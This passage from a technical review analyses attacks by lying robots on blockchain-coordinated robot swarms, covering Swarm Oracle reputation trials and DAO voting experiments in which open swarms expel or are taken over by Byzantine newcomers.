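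With four attackers, the swarm therefore cannot tolerate a failure by even one honest robot. An honest robot stuck in a corner can prevent a decision, and one that misreads a landmark can give the attackers a majority. Under the classical limit of 3F + 1, the swarm would need 13 robots to withstand four attackers.

### Four attacks on physical robots

Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 trials with the physical swarm, 160 of them with one to four attackers. Each trial ended when the swarm first agreed on the valuable landmark.

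| Attack | What the attackers did | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Reported green and blue as valuable and red as not valuable | Needed more time and more reports |
| Liveness | Never reported | Needed more time but no more reports |
| Combined | Reported green and blue as valuable and ignored red | Needed the most time and reports |
| Physical | Blocked the red landmark and switched on blue lights | Took as long as in the combined attack but needed fewer reports |

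The swarm rejected every false proposal, even with four attackers. With up to three attackers, the agreed colour was as accurate as with none, and its error stayed below 20. One or two attackers increased the time to agreement by less than half, but three or four increased it sharply. The robots also rejected two genuine proposals about the red landmark because some of their colour readings were poor.

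As a baseline, Pacheco and colleagues averaged all the reports without any filter, which gave large errors when attackers reported the wrong landmarks. This baseline is easy to beat, as in the token economy experiments. Because the true colour values were unknown, the researchers measured error against the average colour that the non-attacking robots had recorded. This measure would not reveal a bias shared by all the cameras.

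In the physical attack, three or four robots could form a wall in front of the red landmark. The contract can penalize a false report or a missing one, but no message records that one robot pushed or blocked another. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that robots could report such behaviour and vote on who was responsible, but they did not test this.

### How reputation changes

After each decision, the contract takes the deposits of the robots that voted with the minority and creates a fixed number of new tokens. It shares both equally among the robots in the majority, so each of them gains

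(I + D) / m

where I is the number of new tokens, D is the total deposited by the minority, and m is the number of robots in the majority. A robot with more tokens makes larger deposits and so has more weight in later votes.

Suppose 12 robots start with 90 tokens each, and three of them are attackers. Each robot deposits 30 tokens per report, and the contract creates 360 new tokens after each decision, in line with most of the experiments. The attackers report that the green landmark is valuable, and five honest robots report that it is not. Each of those five gains (360 + 90) / 5 = 90 tokens and now has 180. The attackers fall to 60 each, which reduces their combined share of all tokens from 25% to 12.5%.

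The other four robots did not report and still have 90 tokens each, but each one's share falls from 8.3% to 6.3% because the total has grown. The contract penalizes silent attackers this way, but in this example all four are honest robots that did not reach the landmark in time. Over many decisions, a slow robot or one that works far from the others could lose much of its influence without doing anything wrong.

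Pacheco and colleagues tested repeated decisions in 400 simulated trials, using colour readings recorded by the physical robots. Four of the 12 robots were attackers, so they began with a third of the tokens. In most trials, their share fell steadily. After about five agreements, the average time to reach the next one had fallen from 6 minutes to 3.7, and the number of reports from 22 to 13. When the contract created no new tokens, attackers that never reported kept their share. Attackers that blocked other robots lost tokens slowly, because they also delayed the decisions that would have penalized them.

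In five of the 400 trials, the attackers won and ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. Pacheco and colleagues left these trials out of their graphs because an attack by a third of the robots, combined with an honest error, exceeds what the system is designed to withstand. The graphs therefore show only trials in which the swarm recovered. In the excluded trials, the rule that normally takes influence from liars gave the attackers enough tokens to decide later votes, and the robots had no other way to regain control. Nobody could have detected this from an outside blockchain that received only the result.

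None of the 40 physical trials with four attackers failed in this way. This is weak evidence that physical swarms are safer, because 40 trials would probably contain no failures even at the simulated rate of one in 80.

### When nobody can check a claim

Most of these systems depend on a second robot being able to visit the same place. Food sources and landmarks stay where they are, and several robots can see the same scene in a map. The information market is a partial exception, because a buyer finds out whether directions were right by following them. However, the contract does not use that result. It pays sellers according to how well they agree with one another, so it would reward false directions if most sellers gave the same ones.

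Reports about things that do not exist are a problem even when all the honest robots behave correctly. If an attacker reports a purple landmark that does not exist, robots that search for it find nothing to measure, so they may never send enough reports to reject it. Swarm Oracle allows only three open proposals in its usual setting, so three imaginary landmarks could stop all other decisions. An attacker can keep trying even after losing most of its tokens, because its deposit shrinks with its balance.

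The Swarm Oracle robots search for a proposed landmark for a limited time and then drive to the closest match they find. If the colour there is too different, the deposit still counts towards closing the proposal, and the contract drops the proposal after enough of these deposits. Pacheco and colleagues also suggest requiring a minimum reputation to open a proposal or closing proposals after a fixed time, but a time limit would also remove true reports about places that few robots can reach.

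Robots may also vote without visiting the site they are voting on. All reports are public, so a robot can copy those of its most reputable peers and still earn tokens. Eight matching reports might then rest on only three or four real measurements. Pacheco and colleagues propose hiding the votes until a round closes, much like the hashed reports suggested for the token economy. But a robot that never moved and always voted "yes" would still profit if most proposals were true.

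A changing environment causes a different kind of error. Suppose five robots find food at a patch and vote "yes", other robots then empty it, and three later visitors vote "no". Under the rules of Zhao and colleagues, the contract records a patch that no longer exists and takes the deposits of the three robots with the latest information. The experiments did not test this, because the food sources and landmarks stayed in place. The published algorithm for Swarm Oracle adds each accepted value to a list but has no step for removing outdated values.

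The foraging contract handles change better because one report that a patch is empty updates the list in the next block, but this also lets one lying robot falsify the list. A contract could combine the two approaches by marking an entry as doubtful after a single report and sending other robots to check it, but removing it only after a two-thirds vote. The fact would still have to stay the same for longer than the visits take, which was several minutes in a small arena and could be hours in a forest. Later visitors cannot confirm a passing animal or a brief flare-up of fire, so the swarm has to rely on the robots that were there at the time.

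## Open swarms that vote robots out, 2026

A robot whose false reports stay just within the 2023 contract's threshold gets its stake back and can send more false reports in the next round. Strobel and colleagues foresaw this attack but expected it to do little damage, because each false report must stay close to the estimate and the honest robots should outweigh the dishonest ones.

Zakir and colleagues tested this attack in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. They used a threshold of 10 percentage points, the value they attribute to the 2023 study. Each liar reported about 9 points below the current mean, with a little random noise so that the liars' reports would not be identical.

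### How far small lies move the estimate

The size of the bias follows from the contract's rules, although neither paper calculates it. Let p be the true share of white tiles and m the current estimate. Suppose that liars send a fraction f of the accepted reports and always report m − d, while the honest reports average p. The average of a new round is then

(1 − f)p + f(m − d)

The estimate stops moving when this average equals m, which happens at

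m = p − f·d / (1 − f)

With a true share of 25%, a third of the reports false and d = 9 points, the estimate settles at 20.5%, which is 4.5 points too low. Starting from 25%, it gets close to that value in three rounds. The liars first report 16%, which lowers the estimate to 22%. They then report 13%, which lowers it to 21%, and the third round lowers it to 20.7%.

The calculation assumes that the contract accepts every honest report and that the liars know the current estimate and supply the same share of reports in every round. If the contract averages all reports since the start instead of only the latest round, the estimate settles at the same value, but more slowly. With f = 1/3, collecting ten times as many reports still leaves the estimate about a fifth as far from that value as before.

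| Liars' share of accepted reports | Estimate settles at | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.0% | 1.0 point |
| 25% | 22.0% | 3.0 points |
| 33% | 20.5% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 16.0% | 9.0 points |
| More than 53% | 0% | 25 points |

The last row differs from the rest because the estimate is more than 10 points below the truth, so the contract rejects accurate reports and accepts only false ones. The estimate can then fall by 9 points per round until it reaches zero, and the contract divides the honest robots' stakes among the liars.

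Honest reports vary in practice, so the filter adds to the bias even before that point. At an estimate of 20.5%, the contract accepts an honest report of 12% but rejects one of 32%, although 32% is closer to the truth. The estimate could therefore collapse at a liars' share somewhat below 53%.

Strobel and colleagues were roughly right that the damage is limited in a swarm with fixed membership and an honest majority. Under W-MSR, liars can steer the result anywhere in the honest range, whereas nine liars among 24 robots would move this contract's estimate by about 5.4 points if all the robots reported equally often. If robots can join during the mission, however, nothing in the contract keeps the liars below half of the swarm.

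### The same filter in an open swarm

Letting honest robots join can improve a swarm's estimate. Zakir and colleagues simulated 12 honest robots on a floor of 15.4 square metres, more than four times the area of their usual arena. The swarm was too small for the floor, and its estimate remained poor. When an honest robot joined every two minutes until there were 30, the error fell towards zero. Adding honest robots also helped when a third of the original swarm was Byzantine, even though the contract in these tests had no filter.

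The researchers then ran the 2023 filter in an open swarm that began with eight robots. When all eight were honest and a new robot that always reported 0% arrived every two minutes, the estimate still converged to the right value. The estimate had probably settled near 25% before many of the new robots arrived, so their reports of 0% were far outside the threshold.

The filter failed when half of the original eight robots reported 0%, even though all the newcomers were honest. If the four honest robots had reported exactly 25%, the first estimate would have been 12.5%, and the contract would have rejected both the true and the false reports. But early honest reports can be much lower than 25%, especially if the white tiles lie in clusters and a robot has not yet found one. If the first estimate is below 10%, the contract accepts reports of 0% and rejects reports of 25%. Newcomers cannot correct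 the estimate, however many arrive, because the contract rejects their accurate reports too.

The liars that reported 9 points below the mean also defeated the filter, and the estimate moved towards 0%. If a swarm of eight honest robots gains one such liar every two minutes, the liars outnumber the honest robots after 18 minutes. If all the robots report equally often, the liars then send 53% of the reports, which is about the share at which the estimate no longer has a lower limit.

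### Hiding reports until everyone has committed

The hashed reports that Strobel and colleagues proposed as a defence are a form of cryptographic commit-and-reveal. Dorigo, Pacheco and colleagues (2024) recommend the same method in *Blockchain technology for mobile multi-robot systems* to make robots take their own measurements instead of copying.

A plain hash would hide very little in the collective sensing task. If robots report whole percentages, there are only 101 possible reports, and any robot can hash them all and look for a match. To keep its report hidden, each robot would have to hash it together with a long random number and reveal both later.

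Even when reports are well hidden, a liar can steer the result by using the previous round's estimate to choose its report. If the contract also kept the estimate secret, a liar with a working sensor could still measure the floor and predict the honest robots' reports, but it would have to leave a larger safety margin, so its lies would be smaller. Several liars could also agree on their reports in private before committing to them.

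Strobel and colleagues mention contracts that calculate with encrypted reports as another option. Dorigo and colleagues caution that such contracts can require special hardware and that observers can still read the transactions and results in current systems.

Commit-and-reveal also lets a lying robot wait until the others have revealed their reports, then withhold its own if revealing it would no longer help. The contract could keep the stake of any robot that fails to reveal its report, but an honest robot that was out of radio contact during the reveal would lose its stake too.

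### How a vote works

Dorigo and colleagues had suggested that an open swarm could govern itself as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members make decisions through smart contracts. The members are usually people, who may vote on how to spend a shared fund, for example. In a robot DAO, the members could decide which robots may join and which must leave, but Dorigo and colleagues did not specify the rules for this.

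Zakir and colleagues built a simple version in which the contract no longer judges the reports. It averages them, and the robots decide who is lying. A removal takes four steps:

1. **Check.** About every eight minutes, or when the contract asks, each robot examines the other robots' recent reports by its own method.
2. **Propose.** A robot that finds a suspect asks the contract for a vote. The contract opens one when half the swarm, and at least five robots, have asked.
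3. **Vote.** Every eligible robot sends a list of all the robots it suspects. Voting stays open for five blocks.
4. **Remove.** The contract expels each robot that appears on at least half of the lists and on at least five of them.

The other robots then ignore the expelled robot. The contract divides the expelled robot's tokens equally among the robots that voted against it and leaves its reports out of later averages. In the 2023 system, by contrast, a report that had passed the filter stayed in the calculation.

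Robots in the swarm from the start can vote immediately. A newcomer must first submit α valid reports without being expelled, where the designer chooses α. It can vote almost at once if α = 1, but must serve a substantial probation if α = 10.

Each robot keeps its detection method private, so a Byzantine robot can't read it and stay within its limits, as it could with a threshold in a public contract. In the experiments, though, all the honest robots used the same method. An honest robot first looks for collusion, meaning three or more robots with identical or nearly identical reports. If it finds none, it lists the robots whose reports are unusually far from the mean, with a limit that widens when the reports vary more. The Byzantine robots instead list the robots whose reports are closest to the mean.

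Once the honest robots have opened a vote to expel a liar, the liars can put honest robots on their own lists in the same vote. The contract counts only the lists it receives, so if only ten robots vote, five liars can expel an honest robot.

Low turnout is likely when robots meet rarely. Five blocks take 75 seconds at the fastest permitted rate, but the robots often need longer. Simionato, Strobel and colleagues simulated robots with a 10-centimetre communication range in the standard arena in *Analysis and Mitigation of Inconsistencies in Blockchain-Enabled Robot Swarms*. A block took about 100 seconds to gain three successors in a swarm of eight, and about 120 seconds to gain six in a swarm of 24. In a swarm of 16, a robot's record was within five blocks of the longest chain only about 80% of the time. A robot further behind could miss an entire vote.

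### Three experiments with arriving liars

Zakir and colleagues simulated three situations, each starting with 12 robots. In the first, some of the original robots were Byzantine. In the second, the original swarm was honest but every newcomer was Byzantine. In the third, an honest swarm tried to grow while about half of the newcomers were Byzantine.

They tested each situation with crude liars, which always reported 0%, and with subtle liars, which reported about 9 points below the mean. They used α = 1 and α = 10, with ten one-hour runs per setting. The white tiles again covered 25% of the floor but were clustered in two corners, so honest robots' estimates varied more than on a mixed floor.

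Every expulsion brought in new robots. The last two rows of the table show how this changes the swarm on average. They are calculated from the settings, not measured in experiments.

| | Existing liars | Takeover | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine robots among the first 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrivals after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes | None | Two Byzantine robots each time | New robots, half Byzantine |
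| Robots added per expulsion | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that an added robot is Byzantine | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Net change after expelling a liar | 0.5 more liars, 1.5 more honest robots | 1 more liar | 1 more honest robot |
| Net change after expelling an honest robot | 1.5 more liars, 0.5 more honest robots | 2 more liars, 1 fewer honest robot | 1 more liar |

In the takeover test, even a correct expulsion therefore leaves the swarm with one more Byzantine robot. The researchers added no Byzantine robots in the last 15 minutes of any run, so they could measure how well the swarms removed those already present.

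Zakir and colleagues present their results mainly as graphs. They report correct removals as a share of all Byzantine robots that were ever in the swarm, and mistaken removals as a share of all honest ones.

| Test and type of liar | Correct removals | Mistaken removals | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing liars, crude | Similar for both values of α | Fewer with α = 10 | Larger and more variable with α = 1 |
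| Existing liars, subtle | Many more with α = 10 | More than with crude liars, for both values of α | Within 5 points for both |
| Takeover, crude or subtle | More with α = 10 | Fewer with α = 10 | Falls with α = 10, stays high with α = 1 |
| Growth, crude or subtle | Similar to the first test, with α = 1 weakest against subtle liars | More than in the first test, even with α = 10 | Low with α = 10 |

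The longer probation worked at least as well as the shorter one in all three tests. It made the most difference in the takeover test, because all the original voters were honest and only newcomers could corrupt the vote.

### Liars that were there from the start

The subtle liars in the first test made up a third of the original swarm and still about a third after an hour of voting. The robots had expelled many of them, but half of the replacements were also Byzantine. The remaining error of up to 5 points is close to the 4.5 points that the formula gives for f = 1/3. Voting thus kept the liars' share from growing but did not reduce their influence on the estimate.

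When the Byzantine robots lied crudely, their number eventually fell for both values of α. The swarms with α = 1 expelled more robots in total, but many of those expelled were honest.

### The takeover test

Ten Byzantine robots arrive on schedule during the first 32 minutes, and each expulsion adds two more. If every robot votes, 12 Byzantine robots with voting rights are enough to put any of the 12 honest robots on half the lists. With α = 1, a Byzantine robot needs only one report to gain voting rights, so there can soon be 12 Byzantine voters.

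The Byzantine share of the swarm rose as high as 80% with α = 10 and 100% with α = 1. In the last 15 minutes, it fell below a third with α = 10. With α = 1, the Byzantine robots remained in control and the error stayed high.

When 80% of the robots were liars, the honest minority still had most of the votes. This did not protect the swarm's estimate, because newcomers can submit reports before they can vote. If crude liars send 80% of the reports, the average is 5%. The swarm later expelled most of the liars and removed their reports, but if it had acted on its estimate before then, it would have been badly wrong.

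The recovery also depended on the experimenters stopping new arrivals. While every expulsion brought in two more Byzantine robots, the swarm could not reduce their number, however accurately it voted. The test shows that a long probation lets honest voters survive a temporary influx of Byzantine robots and expel them afterwards, but not that the voters could withstand an influx that continued.

Swarms with α = 1 expelled fewer robots than those with α = 10 because the liars had voted out so many of the original robots that the swarm could no longer produce blocks. Without new blocks, the contract could not process any more votes.

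### Growing while half the newcomers lie

In the third test, the swarm nearly tripled in size under both values of α, then shrank as expulsions continued. With α = 10, it ended at almost twice its original size, with almost no subtle liars left. More of them remained with α = 1.

The swarm also expelled many honest robots, particularly when the false reports were subtle. These losses mattered little here because replacements were free and arrived at once. A real owner might not send another robot after the swarm had expelled a working one and divided the owner's tokens among the voters.

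Because voters receive a share of those tokens, self-interested robots also have a reason to vote against wealthy members. Honest robots tend to accumulate tokens, so they would be attractive targets. The simulated honest robots voted only according to their detection method, so this incentive did not affect them.

### When honest robots look like colluders

Many of the mistakes come from the rule against collusion. The rule is meant to catch liars that send the same false number, but accurate robots that have measured the same floor for an hour should also send nearly the same number, so more honest robots come under suspicion as their estimates converge. Zakir and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the detection method as a simple example rather than their main contribution.

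The paper gives the tolerance for detecting collusion as 7 points on either side of the swarm mean. Taken literally, this would place an accurate robot 2 points from the mean in the suspicious range, but not a subtle liar 9 points below it. The description could also mean that reports are suspicious when they are close to one another, which would catch a group of subtle liars. The researchers have published their code, so others can check which rule the robots used.

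The takeover test suits this detector especially well because all the newcomers are Byzantine and lie in the same direction by nearly the same amount. Byzantine robots that varied their reports more, or took turns lying, would be harder to recognize as a group. A better detector might catch them, but the experiments test the voting rules only with this one.

Privacy may also protect the detector less than intended. The robots send their lists of suspects to the contract, and every participant in a blockchain can normally read its transactions. After several votes, a liar could compare the lists with the reports and work out roughly which behaviour attracts suspicion, though the simulated liars did not try this.

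### Attackers that outlast probation

Probation doesn't identify liars, because a robot can send ten honest reports, gain the right to vote, and then begin to lie or accuse honest robots. If enough robots do this together, they can take over the vote as liars did with α = 1, only later. The three experiments didn't test this strategy, since every Byzantine robot in them lied from its first report.

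Zakir and colleagues argue that a DAO can handle such attackers because its members can judge a robot's whole history. Their own detector looks only at recent reports, so that old data doesn't outweigh current behaviour. This helps against a robot that has just started to lie about the floor, but not against one that keeps reporting accurately and lies only in its votes, because the detector doesn't examine voting records.

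The paper also doesn't state how many newcomers completed their ten reports within the hour. If few did, the original members effectively controlled the swarms with α = 10, and the experiments compared swarms in which almost no newcomers could vote with swarms in which voting was open to them. Testing a swarm in which newcomers never gain the vote would show how much of the benefit came from limiting the vote to original members.

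The researchers list other voting rules a swarm could use but do not test them. In conviction voting, a robot's vote gains weight the longer it stays on the same suspect. If each step adds a fifth of the remaining distance to the maximum, the vote reaches 20% of its maximum weight after one step, 36% after two and 49% after three. Established accusations would then outweigh those of a newly arrived group, though that group could still build up weight by keeping its votes on the same suspect.

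Another option is multisignature voting, in which a chosen group, such as the original members, must approve each expulsion. This protects the swarm from newcomers but gives lasting power to the original members, some of whom may be Byzantine, as in the first test.

In quadratic voting, a robot pays the square of the number of votes it buys, so each extra vote costs more than the last and wealthy robots cannot easily dominate. Ten votes, for example, cost 100 tokens. But a robot that splits 100 tokens equally among four identities can buy five votes with each, or 20 in total, so the rule works only if the swarm can prevent such Sybil attacks.

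### Who controls the entrance?

Zakir and colleagues rely on limiting arrivals to prevent Sybil attacks. In their simulations, new robots appear only on a schedule or after an expulsion. The experimenters set these limits, and the robots cannot enforce them on outsiders. In a real open swarm, someone would have to turn away surplus arrivals, or the contract would have to admit only a few new keys at a time. An attacker could then fill those places with its own keys before honest robots got in.

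The voting scheme makes identities more valuable than they were in the 2020 Sybil experiment, where the cost of each reading limited an attacker's influence. Here each eligible identity has one vote, whatever it owns, so a single machine that gets ten identities through probation has ten votes. Staking tokens on reports makes probation more expensive, but an identity that reports accurately gets its stake back. None of the three experiments included a robot with several identities.

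The robots also cannot change the rules of their DAO. They vote on who stays, but the designer sets the length of a vote, the share of lists needed for an expulsion, and α. Zakir and colleagues suggest letting robots or human owners amend these rules by a larger majority, with a delay before any change takes effect so others can object. This would let a swarm lengthen probation during an attack, but a group of liars with enough votes could also shorten it.

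### Running out of robots that can seal blocks

Only the original robots seal blocks in these experiments. Newcomers can report and eventually vote, but they never replace an expelled sealer. With 12 sealers, at least seven must remain active because each robot is limited in how often it can seal. If the list of sealers doesn't shrink when robots leave, the sixth expulsion from the original group stops the chain.

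In the first test, expelling all four original liars leaves eight sealers. Mistakenly expelling two of those eight would then halt the swarm, even if many honest newcomers had joined by then. An open swarm that replaces its members over a long mission would also halt without any attack, once enough of its founders had broken down or left.

Simionato and colleagues propose a remedy for chains that stall because the robots have scattered. A robot temporarily increases its communication range when its latest block is too old, which reduced inconsistencies in their simulations. The longer range can reconnect a scattered swarm but cannot bring back sealers the swarm has expelled.

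The swarm could instead promote newcomers to sealers. The protocol already lets existing sealers add others by majority vote, and the original robots could require a much longer probation before newcomers seal blocks than before they vote. Promoting newcomers is riskier than letting them vote, since a majority of Byzantine sealers would control the record.

### Four runs with physical robots

Zakir and colleagues repeated the takeover test with physical Pi-pucks, once for each combination of liar and α. Each run started with eight honest robots on one square metre of floor, and the swarm could grow to 24. Checks for liars ran every two and a half minutes instead of every eight, so that the test fit into the robots' battery life. After an expulsion, the researchers waited two minutes before adding replacements. Once 24 robots were active, the researchers added no more and let expulsions continue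 for two rounds or at most 15 minutes.

They also ran ten simulations of each combination with the same changes. The number of physical robots rose and fell broadly as in the simulations, so the contract and the voting procedure can run on small robots with local communication. One physical run per setting is not enough to show how often a takeover succeeds, or whether α = 10 is reliably better than α = 1 outside the simulator.

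The physical arena was also more crowded than the simulated one, starting with eight robots per square metre compared with about three. Robots that meet more often receive blocks sooner and are less likely to miss a vote. The physical runs therefore did not test voting under the sparse contact that small swarms had in the 2023 experiments.
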